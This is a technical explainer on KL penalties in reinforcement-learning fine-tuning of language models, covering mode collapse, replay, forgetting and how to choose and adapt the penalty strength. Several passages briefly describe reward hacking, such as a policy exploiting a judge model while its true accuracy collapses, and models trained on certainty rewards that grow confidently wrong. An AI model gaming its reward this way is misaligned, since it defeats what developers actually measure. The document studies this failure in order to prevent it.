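With a KL penalty, training settles on a policy that gives each next step either zero probability or its reference probability multiplied by $e^{p/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $p$ is the chance that a path through that step will be valid. Two steps that are equally likely to succeed keep their original proportions. If only one step can succeed, and it always does, then at $\beta = 0.2$ the policy takes it 89% of the time if the reference took it 5% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the reference took it 0.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a penalty preserves variety when the starting model is capable and hinders learning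 when the model is weak, and they suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

The experiments, on a network of 100 points, agree with the theory. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the pairs of points in its training set, but ended up with a single path for each pair. As the variety of paths shrank, accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. On new pairs, the penalty limited both overfitting and improvement. The model had only one layer, so the experiments can't show what penalty strength would suit a large language model.

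### Penalty or replay

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested the trade-off on language models. They built tasks with many right answers and wrote programs that check whether an answer is right and also identify which solution it is. Their measure of variety is the probability that two right answers to the same problem are different solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training reduced this probability in 14 of 15 combinations of task and algorithm.

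One proposed alternative to a KL penalty is replay. The program stores one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds, up to 16 per problem. It then keeps training the model on these examples with equal weight, so a solution found once counts as much as one found a thousand times.

They compared replay with KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. The table shows results for the strongest penalty on two tasks. In the first, the model picks ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. In the second, it solves algebra problems, and different sequences of steps count as different solutions.

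| Task and measure | Neither | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, pass@8 | 0.53 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| Snacks, variety | 0.00 | 0.931 | 0.557 |
| Algebra, pass@8 | 0.46 | 0.207 | 0.816 |
| Algebra, variety | 0.00 | 0.099 | 0.039 |

On the snack task, the KL penalty was slightly better than replay on pass@8 and much better on variety. The untrained model already had a variety of 0.91 on that task, so staying close to it helped. On algebra, the same penalty more than halved pass@8 compared with training that used neither the penalty nor replay.

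The quality of the reference probably explains the difference. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had a pass@8 of 0.88 on the snack task but only 0.23 on algebra. The smaller model probably didn't start out better at algebra, so a strong penalty held it close to a policy that usually failed. Wang and colleagues predict this pattern.

The algebra result is stronger evidence against a penalty strength of 0.3 than against KL penalties in general, because most projects with checkable rewards use far lower values. Still, replay did well on both tasks with the same settings. Averaged over the three tasks where the researchers could measure the starting model's variety, a KL penalty that matched replay's variety gave fewer right answers than replay did.

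A penalty can only keep solutions that the reference already gives, while replay is limited to those the model finds during training. Replay also needs a program that can tell solutions apart. On ordinary mathematics tests, the program checks only the final answer, so replay stores a single solution for each problem. Even so, replay recovered most of the loss in pass@32 on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. The score was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after training without replay and 85.0% after training with it.

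### How a penalised policy can still collapse

In theory, even a very weak KL penalty keeps equally correct answers in the same proportions as in the reference, as the tilting formula showed. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference with its wrong answers removed, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls the filtered model. Among policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

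A real network can't represent the filtered model exactly, because it gives every possible answer some probability, including the wrong ones. Training therefore has to choose between imperfect policies, and it prefers one policy to another when

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \;>\; \beta\times\text{increase in KL divergence}.$$

The paper illustrates this with five answers, three of them right. The reference policy gives the right answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and it gives each wrong answer 0.25. The table compares two policies that training might reach.

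| Policy | Probabilities of the three right answers | Accuracy | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 0.44 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 1.22 |

The varied policy is much closer to the filtered model, but the concentrated one is right more often. Its accuracy is 0.05 higher and its KL is 0.78 nats larger, so it has the higher penalised reward whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

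At the strengths that developers use for mathematics, a KL penalty gives a policy little incentive to keep its answers varied. Suppose a policy drops nine of ten equally common right answers and always gives the tenth. Its KL divergence rises by 2.3 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.0023 at $\beta = 0.001$. If accuracy also rises by a quarter of a percentage point, the change increases the objective. This may be why the penalties in Xu and colleagues' experiment didn't raise pass@256.

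The argument shows how collapse can happen, but not how often it does. How much variety a large model loses depends on which policies it can represent and which of them training finds. A stronger penalty would preserve more variety but reduce accuracy on hard problems, as the earlier table shows.

Developers can also train towards the filtered model directly by sampling answers from the reference, keeping the right ones and training the model to imitate them. This minimises the forward KL divergence from the filtered model, which becomes very large if the model stops giving even one of the right answers. But if the reference is right only once in 10,000 attempts, each training example takes about 10,000 samples.

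### Rewards for the model's own certainty

Some rewards are easy to compute exactly but don't check whether an answer is right. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for certainty, measured in four ways. Developers try such rewards when they have no tests to run. One measure, self-certainty, is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. The other three are how concentrated those probabilities are, how probable the whole answer is, and how much more probable the most likely token is than the second.

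The model soon learned to be confident even when it was wrong. With self-certainty as the reward, its answers shrank from about 7,350 tokens to 607, and its accuracy on new programming problems fell. The table gives peak and final accuracy for each run.

| Reward | No penalty, peak | No penalty, end | β = 0.005, peak | β = 0.005, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
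| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Answer probability | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Lead of the top token | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

The penalty seems to help most with self-certainty, but that row compares step 80 of the penalised run with step 200 of the other. Answer lengths, a fairer comparison, averaged about 1,460 tokens at step 80 with the penalty and had fallen below 1,000 by step 90 without it, so the penalty slowed the collapse but didn't stop it. The penalty gave slightly higher final accuracy for two of the other rewards and lower accuracy for token entropy. In those three cases, the unpenalised model had drifted to answers of around 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum, and the penalised model to short ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty again slowed the collapse but barely changed final accuracy.

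The effect may be weak partly because the method, like GRPO, divides rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in certainty. At $\beta = 0.005$, an answer that scores one standard deviation higher can move 200 nats from the reference before the penalty cancels the gain.

GRPO training with real tests didn't collapse, even without a KL penalty. It reached 15.4% accuracy at step 100, and its answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens. In a repeat of the training with a longer answer limit, random rewards scored 15.2%, better than all four certainty rewards. The exception was a newer 4-billion-parameter model, for which self-certainty beat GRPO by 41.5% to 34.6% on one of the two programming tests. A developer who can't check answers therefore has more reason to use a KL penalty, but shouldn't expect it to make up for a reward that measures the wrong thing.

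### Does the penalty protect earlier skills?

A model trained on mathematics may get worse at following instructions or answering questions about history, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A KL penalty might help because it keeps the model close to the version that had those skills. Two 2025 studies tested related ideas and seem at first to disagree.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model on new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use, and a robot model on a new task in moving objects. They used either reinforcement learning or supervised training on example answers, with many different settings. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less loss of older skills. The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task.

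They also ran a small experiment, training an image classifier to sort digits into odd and even. The task allowed many correct labellings, and they could calculate the ideal one for training. Supervised training on this labelling, the one closest to the classifier's original behaviour, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning came from ending up closer to the starting model, and supervised training could achieve the same with the right examples.

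The reinforcement learning in that study had no KL penalty. The trained model stayed close to the starting model because it learned from its own answers, which were already probable under the starting model. The link between KL divergence and forgetting therefore doesn't show that adding a penalty would help.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the loss of other skills. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, with or without the KL penalty. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when its examples were recent answers from the model itself. Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the protection to this "on-policy" data rather than to the penalty.

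The two results are compatible. Training on the model's own answers keeps the KL divergence small, and a small divergence is associated with little forgetting. A KL penalty also keeps the divergence small, so it may add little when the training data already do. It could matter more in long runs, or when the model trains on answers from an outdated copy of itself.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a mathematical account based on a simple model from *Retaining by Doing*. The model's behaviour is a mixture of an old skill, with weight $w$, and a new one, with weight $1-w$. In the simplest case the two skills never produce the same output, and the model already performs both perfectly, so only the weight can change. Supervised training on examples of the new skill then minimises

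$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

This is smallest at $w = 0$, so the model loses the old skill completely during training, even though it had learned it perfectly. The examples never show the old skill, so any probability the model keeps for it counts as an error.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead minimises the reverse KL divergence from a target policy. If the target gives the old skill a share $\alpha$, the loss is

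$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha},$$

which is smallest at $w = \alpha$. The model keeps exactly as much of the old skill as the target contains. They also prove that when the two skills overlap slightly, learning the new one disturbs the old one only slightly.

The protection depends on the target. In the paper's analysis, one recent method that favours high rewards can still abandon the old skill if the new one earns more and the penalty is too weak. Another method can keep only the skills that its fixed reference has. The theorem therefore supports a larger role for the penalty than *Retaining by Doing* does, but it assumes a target that includes the old skill. A reward for mathematics alone provides such a target only if the reference has that skill.

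Old examples help in both kinds of training, for different reasons. In supervised training, mixing in old examples changes the optimum, so the model keeps the old skill in proportion to their share of the data. With reverse KL, the optimum is already right, but the samples may not include the old skill. If that skill accounts for 1% of the model's answers, about 53% of batches of 64 answers contain no example of it, and training on those batches looks the same as training on the new skill alone. Adding stored examples of the old skill, weighted to correct for their extra frequency, fills this gap without changing the optimum.

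Developers usually compute the KL penalty on the training prompts. A penalty computed on mathematics problems directly limits changes in how the model answers them, but it protects the model's knowledge of history only to the extent that both abilities depend on the same parameters. To protect a particular skill, a developer can add prompts that require it and apply the penalty to the model's answers, even if no rule can check those answers.

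## Choosing the strength of the penalty

The strength β of the KL penalty is the estimated reward a policy must gain for each nat it moves away from the reference. Its unit is reward per nat, so if every reward doubles, β needs to double too. The strength λ of an L1 penalty on deviations from the reference is in units of reward and needs the same rescaling.

### Units

The KL, in nats, can be measured per answer or per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that programs usually subtract the penalty at each token but add the reward model's score only once, at the end of the answer. This score has to outweigh the total penalty over all the tokens. Code that averages the KL over the tokens but doesn't rescale the reward weakens the penalty by a factor of the answer's length, and the penalty weakens further if training makes the answers longer.

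Averaging the penalty over an answer's tokens does no harm if the code also averages the reward term. The usual GRPO loss averages both, so the length cancels and β still applies to the whole answer.

When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides the rewards by each group's standard deviation but not the penalty, so β is in standard deviations of reward per nat. Multiplying β by the group's standard deviation converts it to the original reward units. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, this gives $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At β = 0.02, that is 0.01 for a problem solved half the time and 0.002 for one solved 1% of the time, so the same β is five times weaker on the harder problem.

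### Published coefficients

Recent projects use very different penalty strengths. *EXPO* (Lin, Gong et al., 2026) trains models on mathematics with GRPO. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) trains a model on a single scientific or programming problem until it finds a record solution. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) uses a variant of DPO that collects new comparisons during training.

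In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model with reinforcement learning, then use it to improve a larger one. The larger model's reward for a token is the logarithm of the factor by which that training multiplied the token's probability in the small model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives the fixed penalty setting in open-instruct, a public training library.

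| Source | Coefficient | Reward | Where the penalty enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 0.010 to 0.018 | 1 or 0, scaled by the group's standard deviation | k3 in the loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.03 | Log-odds of a human choice | Exact log-ratio, as in DPO |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | Depends on the task | In the loss |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.1, or 0.01 for programming contests | A weight that averages 1 over the attempts | Log-ratio (k1) in the reward |
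| Feng and colleagues | 0.5 to 2.5 | Log-ratio between two versions of a small model | In the loss |

The largest coefficient is 250 times the smallest, but this doesn't mean that the penalty is 250 times stronger, because its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a project with rewards of 1 and 0 used Feng and colleagues' coefficient of 2.5, and its reference policy was right 20% of the time, the best policy under the penalty would be right only 27% of the time. If Feng and colleagues had instead used 0.02, an answer that training made twice as likely in the small model would become about $10^{15}$ times as likely in the large one, relative to other answers. With 2.5, it becomes 1.3 times as likely.

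Feng and colleagues explain why even their own coefficient may not work for another pair of models. The log-ratio equals the small model's reward divided by the β used to train it, plus a constant, so a reward gap of 0.2 becomes 2 nats if β was 0.1 and 20 nats if β was 0.01. Nobody can recover β from the two finished models.

### Searching a grid

The most dependable way to choose β is to train at several values and compare the true reward on prompts held out from training. Selecting on the proxy reward instead would always lead to the weakest penalty tried, because the tilted policy's average proxy reward never falls as β gets smaller.

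Candidate strengths should be spaced by a constant factor. With normally distributed rewards, halving β quadruples the KL divergence, so five values that each halve the previous one cover a 256-fold range of divergence. Expressing the strengths in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy also helps. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their chi-squared penalties, with strengths from 1 down to 0.01 standard deviations, and down to 0.0001 for the language model. They searched a wider range for KL penalties because they had no theoretical basis for narrowing it.

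*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO by training both at a range of penalty strengths, β. It plots reward against KL divergence and uses a language model to judge the resulting texts. Plotting the divergence matters because the same β can leave two algorithms at different distances from the reference policy. One run with a 1-billion-parameter model took about five hours on four A100 processors, so three runs at each of five strengths would take about 75 hours on the same processors.

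The comparison also needs enough judgments. When win rates are near 50%, it takes about 5,000 independent judgments of each strength for a difference of 2 percentage points to be twice its standard error. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces this number. Choosing the best of several noisy results also reintroduces the optimizer's curse. If five strengths are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average, so the developer should measure the winner again on fresh prompts.

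When it is unclear which of two strengths is better, the stronger penalty is usually the safer choice. In the earlier example where the reward model overvalued length, the best β was 0.5. Doubling β reduced the gain in true value from 1 to 0.75, while halving it reduced the gain to 0.

The designer can also use cross-validation to choose λ for an L1 penalty on a rule learned from logged decisions. The designer splits the records into, say, five parts, fits the rule on four of them at each candidate λ, and estimates the value of its decisions on the fifth with inverse propensity weighting. The designer repeats this for each part and keeps the λ with the highest average value. Since the final fit uses more data, the designer can then lower λ slightly, in line with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule.

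Choosing λ by prediction error alone can lead to a poor policy. Suppose a trial assigns two drugs at random, and which one works better depends on a blood marker. The better drug raises the outcome by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The marker leaves a variance of 25 unexplained. Dropping the marker raises the squared prediction error from 25 to 26, or 4%, but it removes the whole benefit of choosing between the drugs. An estimate of the policy's value, meaning the average outcome if every patient received the drug it recommends, would show this loss but is noisier than prediction error. With 500 test patients, only about 250 received the recommended drug, and the standard error is about 0.3. Prediction error is therefore useful for first ruling out values of λ that are clearly too large or too small, and the value estimate can then be used to choose among the rest.

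### Setting a KL budget

A developer who can't afford a grid can decide how far the policy may move and work out β from that. For normally distributed rewards, the formula $\mathrm{KL} = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

To find σ, the developer scores a few thousand of the reference's answers and takes the standard deviation. With σ = 1 and a budget of 8 nats, β is 0.25. If a new reward model gives scores with σ = 4, the same budget requires β = 1.

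The budget usually comes from an earlier project that measured the true reward at several distances. A budget carries over to a new project better than a coefficient does because it doesn't depend on the reward's scale, though it still depends on the quality of the reward model and the length of the answers.

The formula gives only a first guess when rewards aren't normally distributed. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right 20% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.4, so the formula gives β = 0.28 for a budget of 1 nat. The tilted policy then uses 1.13 nats, and a budget of exactly 1 nat requires β = 0.32. No β would bring the best policy to 8 nats, because a policy that is always right needs to be only 1.6 nats from the reference.

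### Controllers

Training may stop short of the tilted policy or move past the intended distance, so some developers adjust β as they go. Lambert describes the controller from the first paper to apply RLHF to language models:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats and β starts at 0.25. If the measured divergence is 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2. The new β is 0.25 × 1.02 = 0.255. If the next measurement is 9 nats, the error is 0.125 and β becomes 0.255 × 1.0125 = 0.258. The clipping prevents one odd batch from changing β by more than 2%, but it also means that doubling β takes at least 35 updates. An early version of PPO adjusted β faster, doubling or halving it whenever the divergence left the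 range around its target.

*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\beta_t\,[1+0.3\,e_t+0.05\,I_t+0.1\,(e_t-e_{t-1})],\;0.001,\;100\big).$$

Here $e_t$ is the KL per token minus a target of 0.15, and $I_t$ is the accumulated error, capped at 5 so that a long deviation can't cause an extreme response. The program smooths the measured KL first, and leaves out the last term for the first 100 steps. The intended range for the KL is 0.10 to 0.20.

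The three gains in this formula also have units, because the error is an absolute number of nats. At a KL of 0.20 per token, the current error raises β by 1.5%. In a project that measures the KL of whole answers, with a target of 8 and a measurement of 12, the same gain would multiply β by 2.2 in one step. The targets are also hard to compare, because a KL of 0.15 per token adds up to 75 nats over a 500-token answer.

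A controller is most useful for comparing runs. Lambert notes that it brings runs with different random seeds to the same divergence. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a PID controller with a target divergence of 0.15 because the same β gives different divergences at different model sizes. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, β ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, with a median of 0.13 and a mean of 0.23. It was usually close to the fixed 0.1 used in earlier work but occasionally spiked far higher. The paper's main findings were the same with a fixed β.

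Those spikes in β are worth recording. When a controller holds the KL divergence steady, pressure on the policy to move towards a new source of reward shows up in β instead of the KL curve. The controller also doesn't test whether its target is a good one.

Feng and colleagues use a controller without a target. It raises the coefficient by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive and lowers it by 1% when the average is negative, within the range 0.5 to 2.5. Falling from 2.5 to 0.5 takes about 160 updates. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) uses the same rule and starts at 2.5, so at first the coefficient can only fall. Feng and colleagues' whole method, of which the controller is one part, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 58.3%.

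A simpler option is to lower β on a fixed schedule. G-learning does this because new data keep reducing the noise, but that reason doesn't apply to RLHF with a fixed reward model. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that a decreasing β beat a constant one in RLHF, although reference resets did better still.

According to Lambert, most developers have gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, and the TRL library no longer includes its adaptive controller.

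### A strength for each situation

A single β can be too strong in some situations and too weak in others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model to improve on known solutions. Early in training, a few attempts were much better than the rest, and a setting that strongly favoured high rewards made training unstable. Later, the improvements were tiny, and the same setting hardly distinguished between attempts.

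Their solution is to fix the divergence and solve for the strength. For each starting solution, the model makes $N = 64$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$. Attempt $n$ gets the weight

$$q_n = \frac{e^{r_n/\beta}}{\sum_m e^{r_m/\beta}},$$

and the program looks for the β at which the KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is log 2, or 0.69 nats. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) Giving equal weight to half the attempts and none to the others would produce the same divergence.

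The program finds β by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the answer. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the divergence is 0.47 nats, which is too low, and at β = 0.25 it is 1.12, which is too high. The midpoint, 0.375, gives 0.74, which is still too high, so the answer lies between 0.375 and 0.5. A few more steps lead to 0.39, where the best attempt has 81% of the weight. The method doesn't depend on the reward's scale. If the best reward were 0.01 instead of 1, the program would find β = 0.0039 and the weights would be the same.

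The method beat the best known results of the time on several problems, using an open model and about $500 of computing per run. Its program for one type of graphics processor ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the method lowered an upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also stores earlier solutions and builds on the promising ones, so these results aren't due to the choice of β alone.

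This β limits how strongly each update favours the best attempts, relative to the current policy. It doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues add the separate KL penalty shown in the table. Bisection fails if more than half of the attempts share the highest reward, because no β can then produce a divergence of log 2. This would often happen with rewards of 1 and 0.

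Lin and colleagues instead tie the penalty to the model's current accuracy. They argue that the reference deserves less trust when the model fails most of the problems in a batch. If $x$ is the share of right answers in the batch, the strength is

$$\beta(x) = 0.02\times\frac{1+\tanh(x)}{2}.$$

This is 0.010 when every answer is wrong, 0.015 when half are right, and 0.018 when all are right. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule raised average pass@32 over six mathematics tests from 74.0% to 75.2%. The whole gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved 22 of the 30 problems instead of 19. Pass@32 was unchanged on two of the other tests and slightly lower on three. A separate change, which trained the model more on problems it solved about half the time, gave 76.3% by itself and 76.7% together with the rule.

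It isn't clear that adapting the penalty to accuracy matters here. The rule's penalty is always weaker than the 0.02 in the comparison run, and Lin and colleagues didn't try a constant 0.015, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting the penalty from that of weakening it. GRPO's scaling already weakens the penalty on hard problems. The effective strength falls by a factor of 3.6 between a problem solved half the time and one solved 2% of the time, while the rule's strongest and weakest settings differ by a factor of 1.8.

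### Deriving the strength from the proxy's quality

If the developer can measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward, theory can supply the strength. Laidlaw and colleagues derive an objective from their theorem on correlated proxies:

$$\text{average proxy reward} - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation and ρ is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. (ρ is $r$ in the paper.) The last factor is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' experiences. The penalty strength is zero for a perfect proxy (ρ = 1). With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.6, it is 2 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.6.

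Suppose a learned policy has a chi-squared divergence of 4 from the reference. The penalty is then $1.6 \times \sqrt{4} = 3.2$, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the policy gains more than 3.2 in proxy reward. If it gains 3.6, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.33 of its own standard deviation. The worst-case objective of Liu and colleagues, given earlier, guarantees 0.38 for the same policy. The penalty in that objective has strength $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$ for a proxy scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which is 1.33 here.

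To estimate ρ, the developer has to measure the true reward on a sample of the reference's behaviour. A rough estimate is enough. With 200 independent measurements and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.045. The strength is 1.6 at that correlation, and it stays between 1.4 and 1.7 if ρ moves by two standard errors either way.

The 1.6 multiplies a different penalty, so it can't be used as β. We can find the equivalent β for a single decision with normally distributed rewards if we consider only tilted policies. Shifting the average reward by $d$ standard deviations gives a chi-squared divergence of $e^{d^2}-1$. The objective is highest at $d = 0.55$, which is only 0.15 nats from the reference. A KL penalty would need β = 3.6 to have its optimum there. Even with ρ = 0.9, the optimum would be 0.57 nats from the reference. The rule is this cautious because it protects against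 every true reward with the given correlation, including very unlikely ones.

In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the formula only to set the range of penalty strengths they tested. Penalties on the policies' experiences worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions alone. They prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in tasks with many steps, so there is no equivalent formula for the usual KL penalty.

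### How the amount of data affects the choice

Several papers from 2026 work out how many records a learner needs at a given β. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study single decisions with $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $n$ records collected by the reference policy. Let $C$ be the most that the best penalised policy multiplies any action's reference probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learned policy falls short of the best penalised policy by about

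$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\ \text{ if } \beta \ge \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

They prove that no method can do better in the worst case. With ten situations, ten equally common actions and 100,000 records, $C$ is at most 10 and the dividing line is β = 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.02 at β = 0.5 and about 0.1 when β is 0.1 or less. Doubling the number of records halves the shortfall at β = 0.5, but reduces it by only 29% when the penalty is weak.

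A strong penalty helps because it makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward estimates. An error of size $x$ changes the log odds by $x/\beta$, which moves the policy about $x^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from $\pi^*$. By the formula for $J$ in the section on what the penalties assume, the loss is $\beta$ times that distance, or $x^2/(2\beta)$. The average of $x^2$ is proportional to $1/n$, so the average loss is proportional to $1/(\beta n)$.

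But these results measure the shortfall on the penalised objective, so the developer can't count the faster learning as a gain in true reward. A stronger penalty changes which policy is best on that objective. Suppose one of the ten actions is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. At β = 0.5, the best penalised policy takes the good action 45% of the time, so a learner that finds this policy exactly still loses 0.55 compared with always taking the good action. At β = 0.1, the loss is below 0.001.

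The method Ji and colleagues analyse also lowers each estimate before tilting, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an action with $N$ records. It therefore discounts actions with less evidence more heavily, which an ordinary KL penalty does not do. In the example, with a 5% chance of error, the reduction is 0.29 for an action with 400 records and 0.58 for one with 100.

The extra caution of lowering value estimates matters more in tasks with many steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a guarantee for Q-learning on logged data with a KL penalty. Without lowered estimates, the number of records required contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ for a task of $H$ steps, which is about $10^{13}$ for five steps and β = 1. With lowered estimates, the factor disappears and the requirement grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$. These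 are upper limits, so Q-learning without lowered estimates may need far fewer records in practice.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves a matching lower limit for discounted tasks. With $K$ combinations of situation and action, an effective length of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps and a permitted shortfall of ε, every method needs about

$$\frac{K\,C\,H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max(\varepsilon,\beta)}$$

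records on some tasks. A method with lowered estimates reaches this limit, up to logarithms, when β is at least 1.4$H$. That is an extremely strong penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total can't exceed $H$, and at β = 1.4$H$ no action can become more than about twice as likely as under the reference. Liu also shows that at small β, a method that trusts its estimates can lose a constant fraction of the possible reward when many actions are rare in the data. The method with lowered estimates doesn't fail in this way.

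These formulas don't give a usable value for β, because their constants are unknown, but they do suggest how to adjust it. As the number of records $n$ grows, the dividing line $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ falls, and a developer can weaken the penalty in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If some actions have few records, it is better to lower the estimates for those actions directly than to make β large enough to cover them.

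### Signs of a wrong strength

The clearest sign of too weak a penalty is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. When the true reward is impractical to measure often, a sharp increase in the gradient's size can be a warning. In a run by Ackermann and colleagues with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew sharply when the policy began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. A very large KL divergence is another warning, although Lambert says this usually means a bug or a broken model. A divergence that rises and then levels off while a checkable reward climbs is normal, even at β = 0.

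Too strong a penalty slows training and keeps the policy close to the reference. Both the proxy and the true reward are still improving at the smallest β in the grid, so the grid should include smaller values. Zhang and colleagues compared three strengths and found that 0.03 was best. The largest held back the updates, and the smallest gave less stable gains.

Lambert reports that when his team trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set the penalty's coefficient β to 0. The instability grew in tasks with more than ten turns and was absent in tasks with fewer than five. The team attributed it mainly to differences between the policy being trained and the copy that generated the answers, which a penalty towards the starting model does little to correct.

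The invented results below show how a developer might choose the penalty's strength. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is the share of 1,000 held-out prompts on which human judges prefer the new policy's answer to the reference policy's.

| β | KL from reference (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 56% |
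| 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 4.1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 7.0 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 120 | 9.8 | 41% |

Choosing β by the proxy would give 0.05, which produces answers worse than the reference's. The win rate is highest at 0.2, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 2-point lead over 0.4 could easily be chance. The win rate falls 7 points at the next smaller β tested, and the developer doesn't know how close 0.2 is to where that drop begins. A β of 0.4 gives nearly the same win rate as 0.2 with about a quarter of the divergence, so it is the better choice unless more judgments confirm the lead.

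The developer should then measure the win rate at a coefficient of 0.4 again on new prompts, and record the KL divergence of 2.9 nats along with the coefficient. If the next reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 4, the same KL budget gives a starting coefficient of $4/\sqrt{2\times 2.9}$, or about 1.7.
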